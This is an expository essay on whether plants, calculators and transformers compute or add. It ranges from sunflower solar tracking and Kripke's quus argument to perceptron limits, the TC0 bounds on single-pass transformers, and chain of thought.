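Following the sun appears to involve more than phototropins, the light sensors that plants use to bend towards a blue lamp. Biologists had assumed it was a special case of that bending. Brooks, Atamian and Harmer (2023), in *Multiple light signaling pathways control solar tracking in sunflowers*, compared gene activity on the two sides of the stem during both kinds of movement. In plants bending towards a blue lamp, thousands of genes differed in activity between the lit and shaded sides within an hour. Most of the genes that responded fastest to the lamp differed only slightly across the stems of plants following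 the sun outdoors. On the plants' first morning in the field, some genes associated with escaping shade became more active on the west side, which suggested that sensors for red light were also involved.

Brooks and colleagues then put plants in outdoor boxes with filters that removed most of the blue light or most of the red. Both groups began to follow the sun on the first day and turned back that night, although they made some extra movements after dark. Sunflowers can therefore follow the sun without much blue light or without much red, and several sensing pathways probably contribute. The result also undermines the inference that similar behaviours within a single species share a mechanism, since bending towards a lamp looks much like bending towards the sun.

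### The sunflower and the solar tracker

In *Sunflowers move by the clock* (2016), Anne Sylvester, a programme director at the US National Science Foundation, compares sunflowers to arrays of solar panels that follow the sun. Engineers can build such a tracker in at least two ways. One design compares the light on two sensors and runs a motor until they match. Another calculates where the sun should be from the date, the time and the location, and needs no light sensor. On a clear day both trackers and the sunflower move from east to west. Changing the conditions separates them:

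| Condition | Tracker with sensors | Tracker with a timetable | Young sunflower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day outdoors | follows the sun | follows the sun | follows the sun |
| Lamp fixed overhead | points up and stays there | keeps to its timetable | swings for several days, less and less |
| Lamp moved to one side in the morning and left on | turns to the lamp and stays there | keeps to its timetable | bends to the lamp, then starts to straighten after about ten hours |
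| Lamps imitating a 30-hour day | follows the lamps | keeps to 24 hours and falls out of step | mistimes its swing and moves erratically at night |

The trackers' entries follow from their designs, while the sunflower's are experimental results from Atamian and colleagues and from Brooks and colleagues. The plant matches neither tracker in the last three rows. It has an internal timetable, but the timetable fades without a daily light cycle to reset it.

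An engineer could program a tracker to imitate the sunflower in all four rows. Telling the two apart would then require a fifth condition, such as waiting until the stem stops growing.

### One shared output and a shared range

One matching output is poor evidence of a shared capability. A calculator that shows 55 after adding 21 and 34 will also show 859 after adding 547 and 312. A sunflower with 55 spirals has no part that anyone could set to 547 and nowhere to read off 859. Being able to read 55 from a seed head doesn't show that the sunflower can add, since a person can also read 55 from a page number.

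There is a better case for saying that the sunflower adds. In the 1950s the mathematician Alan Turing saw that the spiral numbers in a regular pattern of buds can change in only a few ways as the pattern develops. Swinton and Ochu explain that a head with 21 and 34 spirals can change only to 34 and 55. Turing could not prove this, but Douady and Couder later did for a range of models. A head that starts on the Lucas series changes from 29 and 47 to 47 and 76. So the geometry turns a pair of numbers into their sum for more than one starting pair.

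The range is still very narrow. The numbers have to be spiral counts that fit together on one growing head, and they come from the plant's development. The sunflower cannot add 547 and 547, or 2 and 300. The arithmometer's range comes from sliders that an operator can set independently, and the seed head has nothing equivalent.

At least one plant does arithmetic. Thale cress, a weed that biologists use as a model plant, stores starch by day and lives on it at night. Scialdone, Mugford and colleagues (2013), in *Arabidopsis plants perform arithmetic division to prevent starvation at night*, found that the leaves use up their starch at a nearly constant rate, which makes it last almost exactly until dawn. If S is the amount of starch and T is the expected time to dawn, the rate has to be S/T. With 12 units of starch and 12 hours to go, the rate is one unit an hour. If darkness comes early,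 with only 8 units stored and 16 hours to go, the rate is half a unit an hour. The leaves adjust to changes in both quantities, so this process has two inputs, an output and a range over which the output is right.

The range has limits that reflect the mechanism. According to *Regulatory principles and experimental approaches to the circadian control of starch turnover*, the starch runs out about 24 hours after the last dawn even when experimenters lengthen or shorten the day. In a 28-hour cycle, the plant would run out about four hours before dawn. The leaf divides its starch by the time left until dawn on its own clock, which usually but not always matches the actual time left.

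### Whether the plant computes

Philosophers disagree about what makes a physical process a computation. On Piccinini's mechanistic account, a computing mechanism has the function of turning strings of digits into other strings by a general rule. A digit can be any state, such as a voltage, that the mechanism's parts respond to the same way each time and differently from other kinds of digit. The result must depend on which digits go in and in what order. The digits need not stand for anything, since a machine can sort words alphabetically whether or not they have meanings.

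By this standard the seed head does not compute, because it receives no string of digits. The stem's uneven growth seems not to compute either, since growth varies continuously. Having a biological function is not enough to make a process a computation, since Piccinini counts digestion among the clear cases of processes that are not computations. Sun-following has a function too, because when Atamian and colleagues turned potted plants round every evening, the plants lost roughly a tenth of their mass and leaf area. The starch reserve is harder to classify, because Piccinini's 2007 paper treats analog computers, which work with continuous quantities, as borderline cases.

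In *The Nature of Physical Computation*, Shagrir (2022) argues that structural requirements for computing either exclude clear cases or include almost every physical system. His semantic account instead requires a system to implement a formal procedure, represent things in a target domain, and preserve certain relations among those things. An arithmometer qualifies because its dials stand for numbers and its movements preserve their sums. Stomachs, hurricanes and rocks represent nothing, so they do not compute. The spirals of a seed head do not appear to represent anything either.

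The sunflower's clock is a more promising candidate. Drossbucket's *The middle distance* (2019) quotes the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith, who imagined a "super-sunflower" that keeps turning at the sun's pace, about a quarter of a degree a minute, while the sun is behind a tree. Smith saw this as a forerunner of meaning, because the plant stays coordinated with something that no longer acts on it. He contrasted the super-sunflower with ordinary sunflowers, but the plants that kept swinging under a fixed lamp did something similar.

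Whether that amounts to representing the sun depends on the theory of representation. Pridmore, in *Circadian clocks signal future states of affairs*, argues that on one family of theories the chemical states of circadian clocks, including those in plants, signal future events such as sunrise. Morgan (2014), in *Representations gone mental*, accepts that plants contain structures that might count as genuine representations, but denies that this makes the structures mental. The Brains Blog's *Representing plants* (2017) reports the objection that such theories count too many things as representations. If a state represents whatever it is supposed to respond to, then an open valve in a sink represents a turn of the tap, which few people would accept.

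The seed head therefore fails both tests, while the clock might pass Shagrir's and the starch reserve might pass either, depending on how one treats continuous quantities and representation. Shagrir also allows that any physical system could perform some computation under certain circumstances. The answer does not change what the plants can do. Thale cress will still divide its starch by the hours to dawn even if the starch reserve does not compute, and the sunflower cannot add 547 and 312 even if its clock does.

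## Kripke's argument that machines do not add

Some philosophers deny that even a calculator adds. They accept that it gives the right sums, but they hold that adding is more than producing sums, and that no physical machine can do it. Their argument starts from the American philosopher Saul Kripke's 1982 book *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language*.

### Plus and quus

Kripke's example concerns a person. Imagine that she has never added a number as large as 57, and that someone now asks her for 68 + 57. She answers 125. A sceptic tells her that she should have said 5, because by "plus" she has always meant a different function, quus. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* gives Kripke's definition, with ⊕ standing for quus:

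x ⊕ y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x ⊕ y = 5, otherwise

All her past sums fit both functions. The sceptic asks what makes it true that she meant plus and not quus, without disputing her arithmetic or her memory. He can ask the same of people who have added numbers above 57, because everyone has a largest number they have added, and he can define quus to differ from plus just beyond it. She can't reply that adding means putting two heaps of marbles together and counting them, because he will say that by "count" she meant "quount". He considers ten kinds of fact, including her habits, her mental images and the workings of calculators, and rejects them all.

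Kripke presented this as Wittgenstein's argument as it had struck him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality*, he endorsed neither the argument nor its accompanying solution. *Kripke on Functionalism* (Burgess, 2016) describes a 1984 lecture in which he did give his own views about machines. He was arguing against functionalism, which in Putnam's early version treats mental states as states of a program that brains and other hardware might both run. If that is right, something has to make it true that a particular machine is running one program and not another.

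The machine's answers cannot settle which function it computes. A real machine has limited storage and eventually breaks down, so it gives only finitely many answers. Burgess imagines "nultiplication", which gives the product of two numbers if both are below N and zero otherwise, where N is greater than the number of particles in the visible universe. No calculator will last long enough to show whether it multiplies or nultiplies. Stabler (1987), in *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, described the difficulty as the lack of any non-circular way to say that a physical system computes a particular function with infinitely many inputs.

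Kripke held that malfunctioning is not a physical property. This is his answer to the objection that the calculator would go on giving products if it never wore out, and Burgess considers it the most important point of the lecture. A machine malfunctions when it fails to do what it should, and what it should do depends on which program we take it to be running. A counter that jams at 40,000 miles is broken if we take it to be a mileage counter, but it works perfectly if we take it to be a device for counting to 40,000 and stopping, even though its wheels are the same in both cases.

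Normally we can ask the maker which function a machine is meant to compute. An object that fell from the sky would have no maker to ask, and a brain has none either, unless a god designed it and revealed the plan. Kripke therefore concluded that the physical facts alone do not settle which function a machine computes, which is a weaker claim than saying that machines do not add.

### Ross's puppets

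Ross (1992), in *Immaterial Aspects of Thought*, drew the stronger conclusion. He argued that adding excludes quadding, so if nothing about a machine excludes quadding, the machine is not adding. A longer run of right answers would not change this, because one of his rival functions agrees with addition for 10^40 years, by which time the universe will probably have ended, and then gives a result that is one too high. Ross wrote that "the machine adds the way puppets walk," meaning that it only simulates addition, as a flight simulator simulates flight.

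Ross thought that people, unlike machines, do add. Someone who adds 11 and 11 is applying a rule that would have given 44 for 22 and 22, and that fixes the answer for every other pair of numbers, including those too long for anyone to finish adding. Ross argued that no physical process settles every case in this way, so such thinking cannot be wholly physical. Feser (2013) defends him at length in *Kripke, Ross, and the Immaterial Aspects of Thought*.

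An opponent can reply that people only simulate addition too. Ross thought this reply gives up far too much, because it would leave no real logic or mathematics. He also thought it defeats itself, since a person has to grasp what adding is to deny that anyone does it. This is a serious objection to the view that people have no definite concept of addition. It does much less to support the claim that nothing physical could have one, which still depends on the quus argument.

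The flight simulator is also an awkward comparison. It doesn't take the pilot anywhere, but a machine that simulates addition still gives an accountant her totals.

### The missing integer

*Computers Can't Do Math* (Schaengold, 2024) presents the argument to general readers of the magazine Plough. Schaengold describes a first-grader called Saul who does well on a test of single-digit addition. Saul then says that two gumballs at 40 cents each cost 67 cents, and that 50 plus 50 is also 67. Evidently he was never adding, and Schaengold holds that the same is true of all machines.

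The story is persuasive partly because Saul gets an easy sum wrong, whereas a calculator gives 80. Schaengold next describes a closer parallel, a savant who gets every sum up to a million right and says 67 for all the others.

Schaengold's real example is the 32-bit floating-point number, a common format that works like scientific notation in binary. One bit gives the sign, eight give the power of two, and 23 give the leading digits. The very first digit is always 1 for numbers of this size, so it needs no storage, and the format has 24 significant digits in all. Now compare three neighbouring integers, each of which has 25 binary digits:

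16,777,216 = 2^24, a 1 followed by 24 zeros

16,777,217 = 2^24 + 1, a 1, then 23 zeros, then a 1

16,777,218 = 2^24 + 2, a 1, then 22 zeros, then 1 and 0

The format can drop a final 0 but not a final 1, so it can hold 16,777,216 and 16,777,218 but not 16,777,217. That is the smallest positive integer it cannot hold. Schaengold expects a computer with only this format to return either 16,777,216 or 16,777,218 when it adds 1 to 16,777,216. Under the usual rounding rule it returns 16,777,216, because a tie goes to the neighbour whose last stored digit is 0. A program that counts up in ones would therefore never get past 16,777,216.

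This gap comes from the number format, not from the use of a machine. The same 32 bits can instead hold every whole number from 0 to 4,294,967,295, and a nineteenth-century arithmometer with eight sliders can also hold 16,777,217. In languages such as Python, integers can be as long as memory allows, and one gigabyte can hold an integer of about 2.4 billion decimal digits.

Every machine eventually runs out of memory, and a computer scientist commenting on *Kripke contra computationalism* (Feser 2012) concludes from this that all practical machines quadd. But Kripke explained in his lecture how a machine with a fixed amount of memory can add. It takes in the digits one pair at a time, from the right, and outputs each digit of the answer as it goes. For 68 + 57, it receives 8 and 7, outputs 5 and carries 1. It then receives 6 and 5, outputs 2 and carries 1, and finally outputs 1. It only has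 to remember whether to carry, so two internal states are enough for numbers of any length. Kripke also explained that no machine of this kind can multiply all numbers. Limited memory is therefore a better argument against multiplying machines than against adding machines, although both kinds eventually wear out.

Schaengold goes further and argues that, for all the computer knows, its missing integers could be anywhere, even between 5 and 6. People know that there isn't one there. But a short proof by induction on n shows that, for every whole number n, every whole number m satisfies m ≤ n or m ≥ n + 1, so none lies between n and n + 1.

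- P(0) is true, because every whole number is either 0 or at least 1.
- Suppose that P(n) is true, and take any m. If m is 0, then m ≤ n + 1. If not, m − 1 is a whole number, so P(n) gives m − 1 ≤ n or m − 1 ≥ n + 1. Adding 1 gives m ≤ n + 1 or m ≥ n + 2, which is P(n + 1).

Proof checkers such as Lean, which test each step of a proof against fixed rules, can verify this without storing any large number. They have verified far harder proofs, including some that AI systems wrote. A computer can therefore establish facts about integers too large for it to store.

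A defender of Kripke's sceptic can ask what makes it true that the checker is following those rules. When commenters on Feser's post appealed to Peano's axioms, the standard rules for whole numbers, another commenter told them to try "Schmeano's axioms" instead. That is a fair reply for the sceptic, but it applies equally to a person who works through the proof on paper, so it doesn't support the claim that computers, unlike people, might be missing a number between 5 and 6.

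### SolidGoldMagikarp

Schaengold predicts from the missing integers that every machine intelligence on a digital computer will always have blind spots, and that oddly specific inputs will be able to defeat it. His example is the string "SolidGoldMagikarp". When he asked ChatGPT about it, it replied as though he had written "distribute". He adds that GPT-4 did not have this fault, and that floating-point numbers probably had little to do with it.

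The likely cause was that the training text hardly ever contained this string, so training had barely adjusted the numbers attached to its entry in the model's vocabulary. Because the string had its own entry, the computer could represent it, unlike 16,777,217.

The prediction is partly right, because a machine with finite memory has finitely many states and so must treat some different inputs alike. But we don't know which inputs these are, and they could all be longer than any message that anyone will ever send. Schaengold also mentions US Marines who got past an AI-backed camera by hiding under cardboard boxes. This is good evidence about one camera system, but a blind spot does not show that a system has a digital memory, since birds also miss moths that look like bark. Future AI systems may well have blind spots too, but we have to test for them because we cannot infer them from the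 size of a system's memory.

### What opening the machine settles

Many critics of Ross and Feser have suggested looking inside the calculator. *More on the Ross/Feser argument*, a blog post from 2013, points out that physics will trivially fail to settle a device's function if nobody may analyse its structure. A quadding machine needs extra parts to do something different when a number reaches 57, and an engineer can look for them.

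The philosopher Peter Dillard suggests that logic gates have definite functions. Feser answers that whether a circuit is a working gate of one kind or a faulty gate of another depends on what its designer intended. A gate's function also depends on what its voltages stand for. A gate whose output voltage is high only when both inputs are high computes "and" if high voltage stands for 1, but "or" if high voltage stands for 0.

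Suppose that Feser is right, and that each machine below has two equally good descriptions:

| Parts | One description | Another description | Display for 68 + 57 |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing that checks for 57 | an adder in working order | a faulty quadder | 125 |
| a part that checks for 57 | a quadder in working order | a faulty adder | 5 |

The descriptions disagree about whether the machine needs repair, but they agree about what it will display, which its parts determine. Ross himself accepted that physical things have definite structures that explain their behaviour, and gave benzene rings and carbon crystals as examples. An engineer can predict the display from the machine's structure alone.

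*More on Ross and indeterminacy* (2013) describes a small machine in a way that avoids much of the dispute. The machine handles the numbers 0 to 7 and shows "!" when a sum is too large, so 3 and 4 give 7, while 4 and 4 give "!". According to the post, it is natural to say that the machine agrees with addition wherever the sum is below 8. A pocket calculator can be described the same way, and this is enough to state a capability, which only ever covers a range of inputs. Ross could still object that the machine might give different answers tomorrow. But a copied key might also stop fitting the lock tomorrow, and that is not usually a reason to deny that it opens the door.

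### Whether people escape

The quus puzzle is primarily about people. If being finite and liable to break down shows that a calculator does not add, it seems to show that an accountant does not add either, since she is also finite and liable to break down. Her defenders might say that she would answer every sum correctly if she had enough time and a large enough brain. Kripke's sceptic replies that nobody knows what she would do with such a brain, and that she might go insane. Stipulating that she would carry out her intention to add assumes what is in dispute.

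A better reply for defenders of Ross is that grasping a concept is not a disposition to give certain answers. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who regularly answers 10 for 6 + 5 and 11 for 6 + 6. We want to say that she is adding badly, but if her answers determined what she meant, she would be correctly computing something else. Dispositions also concern what she will say, while meaning addition by "plus" has consequences for what she ought to say.

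Feser adds that concepts can be more definite than any picture. A mental image of a figure with 1,000 sides looks like an image of one with 1,002 sides, but the two concepts are distinct. Schaengold's example is 999,999,999,999,999 − 999,999,999,999,998. He saw at once that only the last digits matter, although he doesn't think anyone taught him the method. He grants that a computer could use this method too, but thinks it lacks the ability to recognise that the method is valid.

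These examples suggest that there is more to meaning than a list of likely answers, but they may not separate people from machines. Kripke's sceptic finds it mysterious that a finite mind could be in a state that already contains the right answers to infinitely many sums, and he applies the puzzle to thoughts too. Wein (2013), in *Purity of form and function*, sees no good reason to believe that logical thinking needs the "pure forms" on which Ross relies. A reader who commented on Schaengold's essay pointed out that nobody knows in detail how people do mathematics either. If people do it in a way that nobody can yet explain, the lack of an explanation cannot count against machines alone.

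### The Chinese room and Block's machine

In two other thought experiments, a machine gives all the right answers but is said to lack something else. One is Searle's Chinese room, from *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), which Levesque reworked using addition. A man follows a rule book to give answers in Chinese as good as a native speaker's, but he understands no Chinese. Searle argued that a computer running the same program has nothing the man lacks, so running a program is not enough for understanding.

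The best-known reply is that the man is only one part of the system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do everything in his head, and that he would then be the whole system but still not understand. But the man's own report may not settle whether he understands. In Levesque's version, a person who memorises the pamphlet has learned to add, perhaps without realising it.

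Other critics proposed connecting the program to cameras and limbs to link its symbols to the world. Searle replied that the man would just receive more symbols. Others imagined a program that copies the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle replaced the neurons with water pipes and had the man open and close the valves, and he thought it absurd that the man or the pipes would understand. The idea that a mass of cells understands Chinese also sounds absurd, yet brains evidently do, so the intuition may not be good evidence in either case.

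The other is the program that looks up its replies in a giant table. In the version the American philosopher Ned Block described in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the machine stores every sensible conversation up to a certain length. When a judge types a line, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with that line and prints the next line. When the judge replies, it finds a conversation that begins with all three lines, and so on. Block held that the machine has the intelligence of a toaster, because all the intelligence in its replies belongs to the people who wrote the list. Ross mentions a simpler device of this kind, which fetches each answer in a sealed envelope and hands it over unopened, and so could match the outputs of addition without adding.

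Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the process behind it. He did not require the process to resemble human thought, and ruled out only processes like looking up replies in a list. One objection is that the list would be impossibly long, as a complete table of long sums would be. Block replied that he was attacking a definition of intelligence in terms of behaviour, and that a merely possible counterexample is enough for that. This seems right, but it means that his example shows little about any machine that someone could build.

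Searle and Block both assume that the answers are good, so their arguments give no reason to expect bad ones. But Block's machine has nothing to print once a conversation outlasts the longest one on its list. Anyone who knows how the machine stores its replies can predict this without deciding whether it is intelligent.

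## Proofs that a mechanism cannot do something

The limit of Block's machine follows from how it stores its replies. Philosophers and mathematicians have looked for much broader limits of this kind, and one of the best-known attempts came about three centuries before the electronic computer.

### Descartes and the universal machine

In his *Discourse on Method* (1637), René Descartes argued that a machine might do some things better than people, but that no single machine could have enough variety to act as people do in all the events of life. People can apply reason in any situation, he wrote, but "a machine's parts need a particular arrangement for each particular action" (quoted by the AI researcher Marvin Minsky in *The Emotion Machine*, 2005).

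The machines of Descartes's time fit this description well. A musical clock plays the tune pinned on its drum and needs another drum to play a different one. Descartes's French phrase "moralement impossible" means impossible for practical purposes, so his argument is that life contains too many situations for the limited number of arrangements a machine can hold.

The arithmometer already casts some doubt on the premise, because one arrangement of gears can add any two eight-digit numbers, though it cannot play a tune. In 1936 Turing described a machine without this kind of restriction.

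A Turing machine has a tape divided into squares, a head that reads and writes one square at a time, and a fixed list of rules. Each rule applies to one combination of internal state and symbol. It gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. For example, two rules are enough to add 1 to a binary number, starting from its right-hand end:

- On a 1, write 0 and move left.
- On a 0 or a blank, write 1 and stop.

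These rules turn 1011 (eleven) into 1100 (twelve). A machine that subtracts 1 needs different rules:

- On a 0, write 1 and move left.
- On a 1, write 0 and stop.

In Descartes's terms these are two machines, each with its own arrangement. Turing showed that a single machine can do the work of both, and of every other Turing machine. Its tape holds the other machine's rules in code, followed by a copy of that machine's tape with a mark for the position of the head and a note of the current state. The universal machine finds the marked symbol, searches the coded rules for the one that applies, carries it out on the copied tape, moves the mark and starts again. If U is the universal machine, M any other machine, ⟨M⟩ the code for M's rules and x an input, then

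U(⟨M⟩, x) = M(x)

The rules of U itself never change. Only the marks on its tape do.

A defender of Descartes could reply that the marks are parts of the machine, so each action still needs its own arrangement. That preserves the first half of the argument but defeats the second, because arrangements are no longer scarce. One kilobyte of memory holds 8,192 binary digits, which can form about 10^2466 patterns. One pattern can also serve for any number of situations, as the rules for adding 1 work on binary numbers of any length.

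Minsky concludes that the limits Descartes observed came from old-fashioned ways of building and programming machines, and were not inherent in machines. He is right about Descartes's argument, but this doesn't settle whether Descartes's conclusion is true. A universal machine can run any program, but no one has shown that some program acts sensibly in all the events of life.

### Limits on every program

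The same 1936 paper proved that some tasks are beyond every Turing machine. Textbooks usually give a later version of the proof, about predicting whether a program will ever stop. Suppose a program H could do this for every program and every input. A programmer could then use H to write another program, D. Given the text of a program p, D uses H to find out whether p stops when given its own text as input. D then runs forever if p would stop, and stops if p would run forever.

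We can now run D on its own text. If H predicts that D will stop, D runs forever, and if H predicts that D will run forever, D stops. H is wrong in both cases, so no such program exists.

This theorem applies to programs on any hardware, and the task requires H to be right about every program. A programmer can still write a program that judges most ordinary programs correctly. Nobody has shown that people can judge every program correctly either.

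Time limits what programs can do even where a solution exists. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965 that Turing machines can solve more problems if they have sufficiently more time. For instance, some problems with inputs of length n can be solved in about n³ steps but not in about n². Memory also limits the sums that real computers can do.

### Exclusive-or and the perceptron

The American psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron, an early artificial neural network, in 1958. In its simplest form it multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and outputs 1 if the sum is above a threshold and 0 if it is not. With two inputs x and y, weights a and b, and threshold t, the output is 1 when

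ax + by > t

If both weights are 1, a threshold of 1.5 makes the perceptron compute "and", while a threshold of 0.5 makes it compute "or". Exclusive-or is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1. A staircase light with a switch at each end works this way. To compute it, a perceptron would have to satisfy four inequalities:

Inputs 0 and 0 must give 0, so 0 ≤ t

Inputs 1 and 0 must give 1, so a > t

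Inputs 0 and 1 must give 1, so b > t

Inputs 1 and 1 must give 0, so a + b ≤ t

Adding the second and third inequalities gives a + b > 2t. Since t is not negative, 2t is at least t, so a + b > t, which contradicts the fourth inequality. The proof covers every choice of weights, so neither longer training nor a better training method could help.

Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert proved much more than this in their book *Perceptrons* (1969). Their perceptrons process black-and-white pictures and have an extra stage made up of many detectors. Each detector can compute any function of a few pixels, and a threshold unit then weights the detectors' outputs. They worked out how many pixels each detector needs as input. Three are enough to tell whether a shape is convex, however large the picture, because a detector can check for two black points with a white point midway between them. But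 no fixed number is enough to tell whether a figure is in one piece. To tell whether the number of black pixels is odd, at least one detector needs the entire picture as input.

The result about odd numbers, which includes exclusive-or as the case with two pixels, has a short proof. Suppose that a perceptron gives the right answer for every picture of n pixels, and that none of its detectors takes input from more than k of them. Rearranging the pixels does not change how many are black, so the weighted sum stays on the correct side of the threshold, and so does its average over all rearrangements. This average depends only on m, the number of black pixels. Because each detector uses at most k pixels, the average is a polynomial in m of degree at most k. As m goes from 0 to n, the answer alternates between even and odd, so the polynomial must cross the threshold n times. A polynomial of degree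 at most k can cross it at most k times, so k must be at least n.

A second layer of threshold units is enough for exclusive-or. One unit in the first layer detects whether at least one input is 1, and the other whether both are. The output unit subtracts the second result from the first and has a threshold of 0.5:

| Inputs | At least one | Both | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
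| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The same design works for n pixels. The first layer has one unit for "at least 1", one for "at least 2", and so on up to n, and the output unit alternately adds and subtracts their results. If five pixels are black, the first five units are on, so the output is 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + 1 = 1. Each first-layer unit takes input from every pixel, as the theorem requires. A network whose units have only two inputs can also work if it has more layers, by applying exclusive-or to pairs of pixels, then to pairs of results, and so on.

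The proof about single-layer perceptrons still holds, but it does not apply to networks with more layers, which are a different kind of mechanism. Minsky and Papert knew that more layers would allow more functions, but their "intuitive judgment" was that the extension would be sterile, and they called confirming or rejecting this an important research problem. People have often repeated this guess as if it were one of the theorems. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised a method for training networks with several layers, and exclusive-or was among their examples.

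### One pass through a transformer

Most language models are transformers, a type of network that processes all parts of a text in parallel. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes how they work. The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes the lists through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, the model takes a weighted average of information from other tokens for each token, a step called attention, and then performs a small calculation on the result.

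Each layer processes all positions at the same time, using only what the previous layer produced. A longer text therefore adds more parallel calculations but no more layers. A model with 80 layers runs at most 80 layers in sequence, whether the text has ten words or a hundred thousand.

Computer scientists compare this with circuits made of threshold gates, which are similar to perceptrons. A threshold gate outputs 1 if at least (or at most) a certain number of its inputs are 1. The class TC0 contains the yes-or-no problems that such circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers and a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of the input length n. Deciding whether the number of black pixels is odd is in TC0, because two layers and n + 1 gates are enough.

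Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that a transformer can solve only problems in TC0 in a single pass. TC0 is the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve using threshold gates. They assumed that the model's numbers have about log n bits of precision, where n is the input length. Proofs of this kind replace each operation in a layer with a small circuit and join these circuits. The circuits need threshold gates because attention averages n numbers, which requires a form of counting. The number of layers is fixed, so the depth of the whole circuit is fixed too.

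Their version of TC0 is "uniform", meaning that one program with very little memory can write out the circuit for any input length. Without this condition, the circuits in a family could have unrelated designs for different lengths, and the family could even solve problems that no program can.

The assumption about precision turned out to matter little. *Transformers in Uniform TC0* (Chiang, 2024) proves the same bound for precision far beyond what is practical. The bound comes from the fixed depth, and Merrill and Sabharwal suspected that any design as parallel as the transformer would have a similar one. They called this the parallelism tradeoff, because the same parallelism makes it possible to train models on enormous amounts of text. They also mentioned, without evidence, that the limit might help learning by ruling out unsuitable solutions.

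### The unproved step

To conclude that a transformer cannot do a task in one pass, we also need to know that the task is outside TC0, which is often much harder to prove.

One task is to work out the final order of five cups from a list of n shuffles. Following the shuffles one at a time takes n steps. Combining them in pairs, then combining the results in pairs until one remains, takes only ten rounds for 1,024 shuffles and 20 for about a million. The number of rounds still grows with n, while the number of layers in a transformer does not.

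This is not a proof, because counting black pixels also seems to require going one pixel at a time, yet it has a two-layer shortcut. Nobody has found such a shortcut for the cups. *The Lagrangian Brain* (2026) explains that the task is complete for a class called NC1, which contains the problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve with a depth proportional to log n. If the cups had a shortcut within TC0, every other problem in NC1 would have one too. Most experts believe that TC0 and NC1 differ, but nobody has proved it.

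Other tasks need different assumptions. P is the class of problems that a program can solve in a time that grows no faster than some power of n, and NP is the class of problems whose solutions a program can check that quickly. For transformers in a single pass, with inputs of any length, the position is as follows:

| Task | Precision of the model's numbers | Out of reach? |
|---|---|---|
| Tell whether most inputs are 1 | fixed | yes |
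| Compute the permanent of a matrix | about log n bits | yes |
| Follow shuffles of five cups | about log n bits | if TC0 ≠ NC1 |
| Work out what follows from a list of if-then rules | about log n bits | if TC0 ≠ P |
| Tell whether any choice of true and false satisfies a logical formula | about log n bits | if TC0 ≠ NP |

The first row holds because a transformer with fixed precision can compute only what certain fixed-depth circuits can. These circuits cannot count, and mathematicians proved in the 1980s that they cannot take a majority vote. The second row concerns the permanent, a relative of the determinant. For a matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Merrill and Sabharwal cite a 1999 proof by Eric Allender that the permanent is outside a stricter uniform version of TC0, and Chiang later placed transformers within that version. Together,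 these results prove that single-pass transformers cannot compute the permanent, although people rarely ask chatbots to do so.

Progress on the other rows has been slow. Kolaitis and Sengupta list whether TC0 equals P as an open question. Without the uniformity condition, even very shallow circuits are hard to analyse. According to *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026), no strong limits are known for three-layer threshold circuits. *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* (2026) calls it a major open problem to find a specific task for which two-layer circuits need more than a polynomial number of gates.

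AI systems solved several famous problems in this field in late 2026. In November, Anthropic published a computer-checked proof that circuits which only add and multiply need more than any polynomial number of operations to compute the permanent. *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, explains why the proof does not settle the questions about ordinary circuits, which may be much more powerful because they can also work on the individual binary digits of a number. Here too, a limit proved for one class of mechanisms does not automatically apply to a larger class.

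A long OpenAI paper on multiplying matrices may also contain an unexpected result about ordinary circuits of any depth. Fakti's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports that two researchers found the result there. By their analysis, checking a list of n items for duplicates takes at least n(log n)^a gates, where a is a positive constant. Earlier bounds for comparable problems grew only in proportion to n. Independent specialists have not yet confirmed the new bound, and even if it holds, it is very far from showing that a problem needs more than a polynomial number of gates.

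Some widely used assumptions have turned out to be false. The exponential-time hypothesis of 1999 held that testing a certain type of logical formula with n variables takes at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some c above zero. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes a faster OpenAI algorithm that refutes it. Researchers had derived many other limits from this hypothesis, and Fortnow points out that those limits may still be true but have lost their support. The refutation does not bear directly on TC0 and NC1, but it is a good reason to state the assumption behind any claim that transformers "provably" cannot follow five cups.

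Experts disagree about how soon the question of whether P equals NP will be settled. On 24 November 2026 Fortnow wrote that a solution was still far out of reach for people and machines. A day later Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, wrote that he felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP was not far off. Because everything in TC0 is also in P, such a proof would settle the last row of the table, but not the rows about cups or if-then rules.

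Merrill and Sabharwal suggest that transformers could also provide evidence about the assumptions. If a model trained on a task thought to be outside TC0 perfectly solved much harder examples than it was trained on, this would be a hint that the task is in TC0.

### Chain of thought

A language model does not have to answer in one pass. It can write intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, and read them before continuing. Let X be the input, T(X) the token that the transformer produces for it, and f_k(X) the text after k steps. Then

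f_0(X) = X

f_(k+1)(X) = f_k(X) followed by T(f_k(X))

A model produces each new token by a pass through all its layers, and that pass can use everything written so far. If a model with 80 layers writes 1,000 tokens, its output can depend on a sequence of up to 80,000 layer computations.

This makes the five-cup problem easy. If the cups start as ABCDE and the first shuffle swaps the first two, the model writes BACDE. Each later step depends only on the last order written and the next shuffle on the list. The number of steps is proportional to n, and no step gets harder as the list grows.

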